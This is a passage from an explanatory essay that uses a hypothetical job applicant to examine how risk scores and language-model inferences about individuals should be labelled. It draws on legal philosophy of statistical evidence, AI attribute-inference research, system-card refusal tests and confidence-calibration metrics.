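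The 91 percent may also overstate agreement between models. Singh and Castillo accepted only models that lowered a prisoner's score for progress in rehabilitation and had similar error rates across groups, which ruled out many other models. Earlier studies without such conditions often found more disagreement. All 78 models also learned from the same releases, which may have hidden some disagreement. In an experiment with artificial data in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026), training 10,000 models on the same 8,000 examples made conflicts look much rarer than training each model on its own random sample did. Medical models also disagree in this way, and *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) found that models with more capacity disagreed less because they were more accurate.

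Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest score that any of the 78 models produces, on the legal principle that doubt should favour the accused. Compared with using one ordinary model of the same type, this reduced the share of non-reoffenders wrongly labelled as risks from 43 to 28 percent, but raised the share of reoffenders missed from 17 to 31 percent. A recruiter could simply print "41 of 78 equally accurate models flagged her". The manager would then see that her flag depended on an arbitrary choice of model, although 41 in 78 is not her chance of leaving.

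### Whether she has a true probability

*The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates* argues that there is no unique way to distribute risk among the members of a population. If 20 of 100 people leave, each may have had a 20 percent chance of leaving, or 20 may have been certain to leave and the other 80 certain to stay. The paper therefore argues against the idea that Bennett has one true chance of leaving and that his scores differ because they measure it badly.

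Dawid goes further and writes of objective individual risks that "there are no such things!" He asks what would make individual forecasts good. They should match the outcomes on average, but a forecaster with no skill can pass that test by always announcing a 50 percent chance of rain where it rains every second day. So Dawid requires the forecasts to match the outcomes in every subgroup that the forecaster's own information can pick out, such as Tuesdays after two wet days. He then shows that if two forecasters with the same information both pass all these tests, their forecasts must become almost identical over a long enough series.

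This almost gives each person a true probability, but it has two limitations. The number depends on the forecaster's information as well as the person, so it changes when the forecaster learns something new. The forecasters also need to agree only in the long run, so one of them could change Bennett's number and still pass. Dawid suggests treating a risk as the odds at which the forecaster would bet, and trusting forecasters whose past bets fit the outcomes.

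In *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), the philosopher Alan Hájek separates two questions: whether one correct probability exists, and which probability someone should rely on. He thinks the first question disappears once we see that a probability always relates an event to a condition, just as "How far away is the hospital?" has no answer until someone adds a starting point. Bennett's chance of leaving given that she is a pharmacist and her chance given her employment gap can both be correct, but Hájek concedes that this doesn't tell anyone which to act on. Treating the number as a personal bet, as Dawid does, leaves the forecaster with much the same choice. A similar dispute continues in medicine, where Jonathan Fuller proposes reading probabilities as degrees of belief about the individual patient. Devanesan replies in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities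 in the Individual Case* (2023) that this misidentifies the issue.

Even if Dawid and Hájek are both wrong and Bennett does have a true probability of leaving, nobody could observe it, because she will take this job at most once and will either leave within the year or not. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) explains that data can prove a model wrong when its average prediction for a large group doesn't match what happened to that group. The vendor can therefore test whether 47 percent of flagged applicants leave, but no one can test whether Bennett's own probability is 47 percent, so the brief should give the figure as a fact about the group.

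### What language models infer from ordinary text

The scoring model works from a fixed list of inputs, such as dates and job titles, but a language model can infer things about Bennett from any text she has written. Researchers have long tried to guess authors' traits from their writing, and *Beyond PII* (2025) notes that language models have made this more accurate and possible on a large scale. A 2023 study by Staab and colleagues drew attention to the risk. According to *Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026), it showed that models can infer attributes such as age, location and occupation from indirect clues. In the simple technique that *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) defines, someone wraps a person's text in instructions to guess certain attributes, aiming to match as many true values as possible.

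*On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) analyzes a post whose writer complains about traffic at the "Industrial Area roundabout", mentions a mall crowded before Maghrib (the sunset prayer) and remembers watching the 2010 Asian Games after school. It suggests that the writer lives in Doha, Qatar, and is about 28 to 33 years old. Doha is a good guess, though other Gulf cities have industrial areas too. The age range is too narrow, because someone at school in 2010 could have been about 6 to 18, which would make them about 22 to 34 in 2026.

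A guess like this can be right for a bad reason. Al Ameen (2026), in *Reading Is Not Leaking*, separates what a system reads in the text from what it gets right by luck:

score = L·r + G

L is the share of questions that the text answers, r is the share of those that the system answers correctly, and G is the share of all questions that it gets right by guessing. Suppose someone's posts answer 30 of 100 questions about her. A system that gets 24 of those right and guesses the most common answer correctly on 21 others scores 45. A more careful system that left questions blank instead of guessing would score only 24, but its answers would be far safer to put in a brief.

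Al Ameen tested four language models and two other systems on 128 questions about invented companies. On 56 of the questions, no system ever gave a correct answer, and always choosing the most common answer would have earned most of every system's score. When the language models supported an answer with a quotation, the answer was correct 49 to 73 percent of the time, depending on the model. Guessing played an even larger part in a smaller test with 16 invented people, roughly as one would expect, because many facts about people are easy to guess from base rates. Al Ameen's software marks each answer as direct, an inference, a prior (a base-rate guess) or an abstention, and a recruiting brief needs much the same distinctions.

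An inference about a person can come from text that is not about them. *InferPriv* (2026) tests whether messages written by AI assistants reveal private facts about their users. A second model sees only the outgoing message and returns up to three guesses. A request for a particular meal doesn't count as a private fact, but a religion or illness that the request hints at could. The instructions tell the guessing model to leave out its evidence and confidence. This is fine for measuring leaks, but recruiting software built the same way would pass on guesses without the evidence or confidence needed to label them. In its survey of privacy research, *Position* (2025) found that only 5.8 percent of published work was about such inferences.

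### Tests for ungrounded inference

AI companies have also tested whether their models decline to make such guesses. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), a safety report on a model that accepts speech, distinguishes two kinds of inference from a voice. An *ungrounded inference* is one that the audio alone could not support, such as a guess about the speaker's intelligence, religion or criminal history. *Sensitive trait attribution* concerns traits that the audio could plausibly reveal, such as an accent. OpenAI trained the model to refuse requests for ungrounded inferences and to hedge when attributing sensitive traits, as in "they sound like they have a British accent". The share of correct responses rose from 60 percent before this training to 84 percent after it. The combined figure doesn't show how many of the remaining errors were ungrounded inferences, which could do much more harm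 than a missing hedge about an accent.

For images, OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, from April 2025, gives examples such as asking "what job does she have?" about a photograph. The score is the share of such requests that the model successfully refuses:

| Model | Ordinary requests | Adversarial requests |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 99% | 92% |
| o4-mini | 95% | 81% |
| o1 | 95% | 82% |

These appear to be the newest figures OpenAI has published for ungrounded inference, and they describe models it has long since replaced. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) introduced new image tests covering subjects such as hate, extremism and self-harm, but not ungrounded inference. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses those newer tests for images. For voice, the *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) reports that testers probed the identification of speakers and sensitive traits, but gives no score.

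The ChatGPT agent card includes a test closer to Bennett's situation. The agent should refuse to make high-stakes decisions about housing, employment or credit from highly sensitive personal data. The agent passed all ten manual tests, but ten is a small sample, so an agent that failed one time in five would still pass all ten about 11 percent of the time.

Microsoft offers developers a comparable test for written answers. According to the source file *UngroundedAttributesEvaluator.cs*, it checks whether an answer lacks support in the supplied material, then whether it contains information about someone's protected class (a legally protected trait such as race) or emotional state. This could catch an unsupported remark that Bennett seemed anxious. It would probably miss "She left her last job after a conflict", which is also unsupported and could easily lose her the job.

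## Whether statistics alone can justify a statement about an individual

A flag that is right 47 percent of the time doesn't justify the sentence "Bennett will leave within a year". But suppose the vendor builds a better model that also flags her, and 95 percent of the people it flags do leave. Suppose also that a former colleague tells the hospital Bennett plans to move abroad in the spring, and that such reports are right 95 percent of the time. If only probability matters, the brief could print "95 percent" in either case and drop the label. Yet many people would feel that only the colleague has told them anything about Bennett. Philosophers and lawyers have argued for about fifty years over whether that feeling is justified, mostly using examples set in court.

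### The rodeo and the bus

Cohen (1977), in *The Probable and the Provable*, imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, only 499 of whom had paid. The organisers issued no tickets, and nobody can say who climbed over the fence. They sue one spectator for the price of admission. On these facts the probability that he didn't pay is 0.501, and a civil court is supposed to find for whichever side is more likely to be right, so he should lose. Cohen thought this manifestly unjust. The organisers could also win the same case against every other spectator, and would then collect a second admission fee from each of the 499 who had paid.

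A court that only counted its mistakes would still find against everybody, since that produces 499 errors and finding against nobody produces 501. Cohen blamed the rule that the probabilities of a claim and its denial must add up to 1. He wanted courts to compare the strength of the two sides' cases instead, which would allow both cases to be weak.

The Blue Bus case is based on a real lawsuit. In 1941 a bus forced a driver in Winthrop, Massachusetts, into a parked car and didn't stop. She sued Rapid Transit, the only company with a bus line on that street, and lost, because the state's highest court held that favourable "mathematical chances" were not enough. *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) discusses a version in which the Blue Bus Company owns 70 percent of the buses in the area and nobody saw which bus did the damage.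 Most people would not hold the company liable, but they would accept the word of an eyewitness who is right about such buses 70 percent of the time, although a verdict based on her testimony is just as likely to be wrong. The philosopher Lewis Ross notes that psychologists have found the same preference in experiments.

The puzzle consists of three premises that cannot all be true:

1. A finding against someone requires only that the claim reach a certain probability.
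2. In these cases, the statistics alone reach it.
3. A finding against this person or company on the statistics alone would be wrong.

The second premise is the hardest to deny. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) describes an attempt to deny it by treating thin evidence as suspicious in itself. If the injured driver offers only market shares, she may not have looked hard for other evidence. That may be a good reason to doubt her, but in the rodeo case there is no other evidence to find. Most philosophers have therefore rejected the first premise and tried to say what a court needs besides probability.

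### What the witness adds

Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, argues that statistics alone lack a causal link to the event in question. In her version of the case, a taxi causes the accident and six in ten of the taxis in town are red. If a witness says the taxi looked red to him, its being red would explain why he thinks so. The six-in-ten figure has no such connection with this accident. Evidence can also be linked to an event by helping to explain it, as a drunken staff party at the red company would help to explain the accident, or by sharing a common cause with it. Bennett's plan to move abroad, for example, would explain both what her colleague said and her departure.

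Thomson's argument allows some statistics to count as individual evidence. For example, a rejected applicant can use figures showing that an employer's workforce looks very different from the local population, because an intention to discriminate would explain both the figures and the rejection. By the same reasoning, a model that flags Bennett because of her two-hour commute may have identified a cause of leaving, while one that flags her because her CV resembles other people's may not have.

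Thomson uses a lottery to explain why the link matters even if it doesn't make the claim more probable. Bert holds five of the hundred tickets, and Alfred tells him to throw them away, saying he knows Bert will lose. Alfred has a 95 percent chance of being right. But Bert could fairly complain even if he does lose, because Alfred implied that he had inside information when he had only the odds, which Bert already knew. A vendor misleads the manager in the same way if its software prints "Bennett will leave" because of the better model.

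A witness who lies convincingly poses a problem for Thomson's causal account. No fact about the taxi caused the testimony, yet a court does nothing wrong by believing it. Blome-Tillmann (2015), in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Statistical Evidence in Courts of Law*, argues that the account leaves no room for a wrongful conviction that is nobody's fault. Thomson can reply that jurors need only be sure enough that a causal link exists, and a good liar can convince them that it does. This reply seems right, but it changes the test from whether the link exists to what the evidence entitles jurors to believe about it.

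Enoch and colleagues ask whether the evidence would have been different if the claim had been false, instead of asking about causes. If the bus had belonged to another company, the witness would probably have said so, but Blue Bus would still have owned 70 percent of the buses. If Bennett had meant to stay, her colleague would probably not have mentioned a move, but her CV, and therefore her score, would have been the same. They call evidence that passes this test "sensitive". This is different from the sensitivity of a flag, which is the share of leavers it catches.

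They deny that courts should value this difference for its own sake. They ask which legal system you would choose for your children, one that convicts only on sensitive evidence or one that convicts fewer innocent people, and they would choose the second. Their reason for distrusting statistics is the incentives that verdicts create. Suppose 98 percent of the people in a stadium haven't paid and courts will convict on that figure. John, who is outside deciding whether to buy a ticket, can expect a conviction whether or not he pays, so the law gives him no reason to pay. If the courts rely on a camera at the fence instead, whether he is convicted depends on whether he pays.

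In *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?* (2018), the philosopher Martin Smith challenges the sensitivity test with the example of a looted shop. A hundred people carry televisions out of the shop, but only one of them has paid, and the police stop Joe with one of the televisions. Suppose Joe stole it on impulse and would otherwise have gone home empty-handed. The evidence against him is then sensitive, because he wouldn't have been carrying a television if he hadn't stolen one. It still seems wrong to convict him only because 99 of the 100 people were stealing. If Joe is the one who paid, however, the same evidence is insensitive, so a court would have to know whether he is guilty before it could tell whether the evidence passes the test.

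In *Sensitivity, safety, and the law* (2019), Enoch and Spectre defend the account against counterexamples, and the 2012 paper had already limited its claim to good evidence of each kind. But software has the same problem as the court, because it can't label a claim about Bennett for sensitivity if the label depends on whether the claim is true.

Smith's own test avoids this problem. Evidence gives a claim *normic support* if, given that evidence, the claim's falsehood would need more explanation than its truth. If the eyewitness is wrong about the bus, she must have lied or misperceived it, or another company's bus must have carried a Blue Bus logo. If the conclusion drawn from market share is wrong, nothing needs explaining, because everyone knew that some buses belonged to other companies. Likewise, if Bennett stays despite her colleague's report, her plans must have changed or somebody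 misunderstood or lied. If she stays despite the model's flag, no such explanation is needed, because five in a hundred people it flags stay.

Anyone can apply this test by looking at the evidence, without first establishing the facts. It also shows why putting a number beside a claim doesn't determine what kind of claim it is. In an American case, *Kaminsky v. Hertz*, the court held the rental company responsible for damage caused by a yellow truck with a Hertz logo, when 90 percent of such trucks belonged to Hertz. Smith suggests that the logo, rather than the percentage, justified the finding, because a Hertz logo on somebody else's truck would need an explanation.

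Smith thinks courts should require both normic support and a high probability, because even a rather unreliable witness can give normic support. He concedes, though, that he hasn't shown why the law should care about normic support. A mistake harms Bennett just as much whether or not anyone can explain it, at least until she tries to correct it.

### Why the intuition might have to yield

One can also accept the first two premises and reject the third. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the case for doing so. Eyewitnesses are often mistaken and easily influenced, so preferring them to better statistics may be a bias that reduces accuracy. Moreover, a court trusts an eyewitness because people in her position are usually right, which is itself a statistic. Thomson replies to this last point that confidence in a causal link may well rest on statistics, but it is still confidence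 in a link between this evidence and this event. Her reply preserves the distinction between eyewitness and statistical evidence, but it doesn't show that the distinction should outweigh accuracy.

Courts have not been consistent either. When several companies had sold the same harmful drug and nobody could tell which one had supplied a patient, California's highest court assigned liability by market share. *Causation, Statistical Evidence, and Toxic Torts* makes the wider point that courts commonly accept purely statistical evidence in cases about poisonous substances.

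*The Blue Bus Paradox is not about Statistics* (2026) argues that a starting probability should count only if the frequency behind it tracks a stable causal disposition of the person or system in question. A bus company's market share is weak evidence of how its drivers behave, but its accident record might be much stronger evidence. In hiring, this test would favour Bennett's own pattern of job changes over the average for pharmacists with gaps on their CVs, though someone would still have to show that the pattern reflects a disposition rather than two bad employers.

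Unlike a single trial, recruiting software can also repeat the same error across many employers. A mistaken colleague misleads one hospital about one applicant. If fifty hospitals buy the same model, they may all wrongly reject the same people, those who seem likely to leave but would have stayed, even if the model and the colleague have the same error rate.

### A match from a database

DNA evidence challenges all these accounts, because it is highly statistical and courts rely on it. In a *cold hit*, the police have no suspect, compare DNA from a crime scene with a database of profiles, and find a match. John Puckett was tried in 2008 after a cold hit, over an attack on Diana Sylvester in 1972. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he was the only match among 338,000 profiles, and about 1 in 1.1 million Caucasian men would match by chance. The defence's expert multiplied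 the two figures and got about a third.

That result (0.31, more exactly) is the expected number of chance matches in a database of that size if the real source isn't in it. It isn't the probability that Puckett was innocent, which depends on how many men outside the database could have left the DNA. Suppose there were 110,000 such men, and that before the test each was as likely as Puckett to be the source. On average 0.1 of them would match, so the probability that the DNA was his is 1/(1 + 0.1), or 91 percent. With 1.1 million such men, it is 50 percent. The search slightly strengthens the case against him because it rules out everyone else in the database.

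The profile was far rarer in a Tennessee case, *State v. Toomes*. Di Bello's *Proof Paradoxes and Normic Support* puts the chance of a coincidental match between 1 in 5 billion and 1 in 185 billion, depending on the comparison population. Even at 1 in 5 billion, with 10 million other possible sources, the probability that the DNA came from the defendant is 99.8 percent. An appeals court upheld his conviction, although the match was the only evidence connecting him with the crime.

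Someone who thinks that probability is enough will accept the result in *Toomes* and want to know more about the possible sources in Puckett's case. Thomson wrote before police had DNA databases, but one of her examples is similar. A witness sees a one-legged, left-handed, bald and extremely tall man commit a murder, and the defendant, Mullins, fits the description. If one man in ten million fits it and there are a billion men, a hundred fit, so the probability that Mullins did it is only 1 percent. Thomson then adds that the killer and Mullins each have a single eye in the middle of the forehead, which is so rare that Mullins is almost certainly the only such man alive. She says the testimony is now individual evidence against him. By this reasoning the DNA in *Toomes* is individual evidence too, while the DNA in Puckett's case may not be. But then whether evidence is individual depends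 on how rare the trait is, and Thomson had wanted to keep that question separate from probability.

Cold hits are easier to justify on the sensitivity account. If the man hadn't committed the crime, his DNA probably wouldn't have been at the scene. Criminals also can't count on a stranger sharing their DNA profile, so people still have an incentive to obey the law. Enoch and colleagues offer this only as a sketch.

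Smith's account rules out convictions that rest on a cold hit alone, because two people may happen to share a DNA profile and that coincidence would need no further explanation. Additional evidence, such as a lie to the police about where the suspect was that night, could supply the missing support. Di Bello objects that two people may also happen to look alike or have similar fingerprints, so almost no evidence that identifies a culprit would meet this standard. In *More on Normic Support and the Criminal Standard of Proof*, Smith stands by the original account but mentions a weaker version, which asks only that an error would very probably have a special explanation. A cold hit arguably meets that standard, since a laboratory mistake is much more likely than a coincidence, while the 99-in-100 figure against Joe still fails. The weaker version gives more sensible results, but it makes the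 standard depend partly on probability again.

### Whether a belief can wrong someone

Smith thinks Joe suffers an injustice even if no court punishes him and someone merely concludes from the odds that he is a thief, without ever saying so. The philosopher Rima Basu defends the more general view that a belief can wrong the person it is about, apart from anything the believer does. Basu's main examples are racist beliefs, including some that statistics appear to support. Defenders of *moral encroachment* hold that moral stakes affect how much evidence a justified belief requires. On their view, a 95 percent probability might justify believing that a parcel will arrive tomorrow, but not that a colleague steals.

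Critics will object that beliefs should depend only on evidence. If 99 of the 100 televisions were stolen, it seems odd to say we owe it to Joe to ignore that. Smith responds by allowing the belief that Joe is very likely a thief and forbidding only the further conclusion that he is one. The distinction is useful for anyone labelling claims as fact or inference, but it may not help Joe, because his employer could dismiss him on the first belief as readily as on the second.

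Moral encroachment also applies to evidence other than statistics. Bennett can lose the job because of a malicious colleague as easily as because of a model, so high stakes should raise the standard of evidence for both. *Statistical Evidence* (2022) likewise denies that reasons for belief other than accuracy straightforwardly show that statistics can't establish legal responsibility. The hospital also has something at stake, since it may struggle to fill prescriptions if a pharmacist leaves without warning.

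Thomson offers a more modest principle about what people may say. If a friend asks whether there is cold chicken in the icebox, you can say you know there is because you put some there this morning, since a mistake would only mean a wasted walk to the kitchen. If a mistake would be terrible, you should look before answering. You may have known all along, but the stakes change what you can responsibly tell someone who will rely on it. Thomson would also weigh what the listener loses by not acting on a true statement. The principle fits a brief rather well because software writes the brief for a reader who will act, and applying the principle doesn't require deciding whether the software believes anything.

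Another moral argument doesn't depend on the claim that beliefs can wrong people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if courts start with a higher probability of guilt for members of some groups, innocent members of those groups run a greater risk of conviction on the same evidence. Similarly, if a model penalises employment gaps, people who would have stayed but once took time off to care for a parent need stronger applications than people without gaps. This is a firmer objection to the score than Basu's because it concerns effects on people, which the vendor can measure.

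### What each view would have the brief print

The manager needs to know what new information would change the probability, and can't tell from "95 percent" alone. If the colleague turns out to hold a grudge against Bennett, the report loses much of its value, but the score is unaffected. Learning that Bennett spent the gap nursing her father wouldn't weaken the report, though it may mean the score came from the wrong comparison group. Even someone who thinks all evidence is statistical therefore has a practical reason to want each kind of evidence labeled.

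Thomson's and Smith's accounts both give a principled reason to mark statistical claims separately. On either account, the brief may say "a former colleague reports that she plans to move abroad" or "95 percent of the applicants this model flags leave within a year", but the second statement doesn't justify "she will leave", however high the percentage. Di Bello considers a version of Smith's test that is easy to use here, which is whether the source would owe the person an explanation if the claim proved false. The colleague would owe Bennett one, and so would the pharmacy board if it had listed her licence wrongly. The model's vendor could truthfully answer that some flagged people always stay. Di Bello doubts that this version marks a real difference in the quality of the evidence, and it may not, but Bennett can use it to work out whom to ask for an explanation.

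For Enoch and colleagues, whether statistics are enough depends largely on how they are used. They see little to object to in using statistics to allocate resources or take precautions, so a hospital could include the model's output in next year's staffing forecast. They are less sure about using statistics to assign blame. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges see risk scores at sentencing only with written warnings attached.

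On Basu's view, if managers are likely to read any version of the score as "she is disloyal", an accurate label may not prevent the wrong, and the vendor should leave the sentence out. Leaving it out has a drawback too, because a manager who sees the 14-month gap may draw the same conclusion and have no figure to check it against. It would also be absurd to withhold a DNA match from a court because the evidence is statistical. The case for leaving a prediction out is much stronger when the prediction is weak and the reader can ask Bennett about her plans.

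## What confidence scores can and cannot mark

The recruiting software could print a percentage after each claim instead of sorting claims by their kind of support. Bennett's licence might get 99 percent, her years at Harlow Pharmacy 85 and the conflict at her last job 40, and the manager could ignore any claim below a chosen level. That works only if the percentages mean what they appear to mean and two claims with the same percentage deserve the same treatment.

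### Calibration on ten claims

A system is calibrated if, among the claims to which it gives confidence p, a share p is correct. In symbols, Pr(correct | confidence = p) = p for every p the system uses. Calibration is a property of a set of claims, so it doesn't show which of them are wrong.

Suppose the software makes ten claims about applicants, and a recruiter later finds out which were right:

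| Stated confidence | Claims | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 5 | 100% | 10 points |
| 60% | 5 | 2 | 40% | 20 points |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of claims in each group:

ECE = Σ (n_m / N) · |a_m − c_m|

N is the total number of claims. Group m contains n_m claims with average confidence c_m, and a share a_m of them is correct. Here the ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.15.

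The Brier score is the average squared distance between the confidence p and the outcome y, which is 1 for a correct claim and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1/N) · Σ (p_i − y_i)²

The five correct claims at 90 percent contribute 0.01 each, the two correct claims at 60 percent 0.16 each, and the three wrong ones 0.36 each. The sum is 1.45, which divided by ten claims gives a score of 0.145. Lower is better for both measures.

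Now suppose another program gives all ten claims 70 percent. Seven were correct, so its ECE is zero, but the scores don't help the manager choose which claims to check. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) warns of this case. The Brier score penalises this program, at 0.21, because it also reflects how well the confidence separates right claims from wrong ones. But a good Brier score can come from high accuracy as well as from well-calibrated confidence, so a vendor should report both ECE and the Brier score.

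Ten claims are also too few to prove much. If 60 percent were exactly the right confidence for the lower group, two or fewer of its five claims would still be correct about 32 percent of the time. Even with 100 claims at that level, the share of correct claims would typically vary by about five percentage points by chance.

### Where the number comes from

A language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. This measures how likely the wording is, which may have little to do with the facts. If the model gives "after a conflict" and "after a disagreement" 40 percent each, both look doubtful although they make the same claim. Another problem arises when a model reasons in writing before it answers. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*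 (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) points out that once the reasoning has named an answer, the model is very likely to repeat it.

Software can also send a model the same question many times and measure how often the answers agree. If 14 of 20 answers include the claim that Bennett left after a conflict, the agreement is 70 percent. Repetition exposes guesses that change from run to run, but not a mistake that the model makes every time. If all 20 runs use the same wrong court file, agreement will be 100 percent.

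The easiest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model for a number. Models tend to round these numbers, as people do. Multiples of five made up 91 percent of the figures from the chat models that Michael and colleagues tested, and 61 percent of those from reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. A model can also express confidence with words such as "probably". *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) found that models asked to put probabilities into words were generally consistent but poorly calibrated, so the wording can mislead readers even when the underlying estimate, such as 70 percent, is sound.

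These methods can give very different confidence levels for the same answers. In one medical test, the stated confidence of Llama 3, a small older model, averaged 97 percent, while its token probabilities averaged 28 percent. Findings also differ on which method is better. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* found lower (better) Brier scores for token probabilities than for stated numbers in every model it tested, though the gap for GPT-4o was small (0.09 against 0.10). Michael and colleagues found that stated numbers were often slightly better.

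Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, compared stated confidence with agreement across 20 runs. They also tried a hybrid score that multiplies an answer's frequency by its average stated confidence, so an answer that appears in 12 of 20 runs with an average confidence of 80 percent scores 48. The figures below are AUROC values, which measure how often a randomly chosen correct answer scored higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Scores unrelated to correctness would get 0.5.

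| Model | Stated once | Agreement | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.68 |

Gemini's stated confidence was almost useless for ranking its answers, while Claude's ranked them at least as well as twenty repetitions did. With only 94 cases, most of the smaller differences could be due to chance. A vendor therefore has to test the method with the model it uses, and again when it changes models.

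### How well recent models do

A hospital can't look up a model's calibration before it buys. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, checked the public reports for nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them. They add that the training that turns a raw model into an assistant tends to worsen calibration, even when it improves accuracy.

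Independent tests have had mixed results, and they cover models that companies have since replaced. In *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026), 15 models answered 200 unpublished four-option questions. Someone who guessed at random and always stated 25 percent confidence would have an expected Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did much better, at 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access. But five models did worse than the random guesser, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a recent but small model, which scored 0.367.

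*Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) reports an average expected calibration error (ECE) on medical exam questions of 0.06 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 and 0.127 for GPT-4o. Gemini 2.5 was the second most accurate of the six models but only fifth in calibration. An ECE of 0.06 would be respectable for a brief, but exam questions come with a short list of answers, one of which is right.

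*When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5 was 83 percent accurate and 81 percent confident on ordinary medical questions. The researchers then replaced the right answer with "insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-5 chose that option only 19 percent of the time, and its average confidence was still 69 percent. The test is a little unfair, because the case description may well have been sufficient, and "none of these" would have been a better option. But a similar situation arises in recruiting software whenever the template has a field for "reason for leaving" and nothing in the file gives one.

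LifeEval, a test by Michael and colleagues, comes closer to an inference about a person. The researchers give a model a person's sex and an age the person has reached. The model estimates the age at death and states the probability that its estimate is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, which the researchers compare with the probability from American life tables. Reasoning models had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for chat models. Calibration also depended heavily on difficulty. Across all models, average confidence was too high for the one-year range (34 percent, when the true probability was about 10 percent) and too low for the 20-year range (81 percent, when the true probability was 92 percent).

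The reasoning models' result is impressive, but a model can do this well with only each person's sex and age. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found poor calibration across 31 datasets for predictions from fuller profiles. The risk scores of the two small models it examined were often consistently too high or too low, though they could still help rank cases.

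A brief also contains several claims, and a single score for the whole text would hide this. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) makes the same point about model answers generally. If each of the six sentences about Bennett had a 90 percent chance of being right, and errors were independent, the chance that all six were right would be only 53 percent.

### A good average can hide a bad group

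The average ECE in the study by Boie and colleagues was 0.041 for questions about skin and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, searched for unnamed groups of questions on which overconfidence and underconfidence cancel out in the average. In 18 of the 48 combinations of model and benchmark they examined, calibration error in the worst group exceeded the overall error by at least 0.06, and that group contained on average 41 percent of the questions.

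The hidden group can also be people. In *Calibrated?*, Testoni and Calixto (2026) added one sentence, such as "The patient identifies as homosexual", to medical questions where it should not have affected the answer. They measured confidence by agreement across ten answers. The added sentence worsened the Brier score of Llama 3.1 70B by 29 percent and that of GPT-5.1 by 6 percent, while "heterosexual" had a smaller effect on both. For GPT-5.1 the change was only about 0.004, but the errors can be serious. On one open-ended question, the model switched from a correct explanation of kidney failure to one based on HIV, which nothing in the case supported, and its confidence stayed high.

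A two-group example shows how such an error can coexist with perfect calibration. Suppose the recruiting software gives 200 applicants with employment gaps the same 30 percent chance of leaving within a year:

| Reason for the gap | Applicants | Left within a year | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caring for a relative | 100 | 10 | 30% |
| Other reasons | 100 | 50 | 30% |
| Total | 200 | 60 | 30% |

Sixty of 200 is 30 percent, so the score is calibrated overall, but it is three times too high for people who cared for a relative. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) describes the same problem in lending. A bank could predict that every member of a poor community has the community's average chance of repaying. Its predictions would be calibrated, but it would deny loans to members who could easily repay.

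Their remedy, *multicalibration*, requires a predictor to be calibrated, within a small margin, on each of a chosen set of groups, which can overlap. An algorithm finds a group and score level where the average prediction is wrong, shifts those predictions, and repeats. In the example, the algorithm would arrive at 10 and 50 percent. Multicalibration is a practical version of Dawid's demand that forecasts match outcomes in every subgroup the forecaster can pick out.

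If Bennett spent her gap nursing her father, she would benefit only if the data recorded that reason. If her CV shows just fourteen empty months, the software can't put her in the right group. Later methods such as *MCGrad* (2025) don't need a list of groups in advance, but they can't recover information that nobody collected. Multicalibration also can't protect every imaginable subgroup, since that would require almost perfect predictions. The 50 people with other gaps who would have stayed still get a score of 50 percent, and each could fairly say the score was wrong about them.

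### Two claims at 90 percent

Suppose the vendor solves all these problems. Further details in the court file make it 90 percent likely that the convicted woman is Bennett, and an improved model gives her a 90 percent chance of leaving within a year. The brief now contains two lines:

> Has a conviction in another county: 90%. Will leave within a year: 90%.

Both numbers could be well calibrated. The vendor could even require calibration separately for record matches and profile-based guesses. The manager would still see the same number for two claims that differ in at least three important ways.

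Matches and predictions fail for different reasons and hurt different people. A wrong match attaches another woman's file to Bennett, while a prediction may be wrong even if the data and the model contain no mistake. Wrong matches mostly hurt people with common names, and wrong predictions hurt people who differ from others with similar CVs.

The two claims also depend on different evidence. Suppose the hospital obtains the full date of birth from the court. Under the earlier calculation's assumptions, a date that agrees with Bennett's raises the probability of a match from 90 to 99.97 percent, and one that disagrees lowers it to 15 percent. Her chance of leaving doesn't change, at least if the model never used the conviction. Learning why she took time off could change that prediction, but not the probability of a match. A manager with time to check only one of the claims can't tell from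 "90%" whether to call the court or talk to Bennett.

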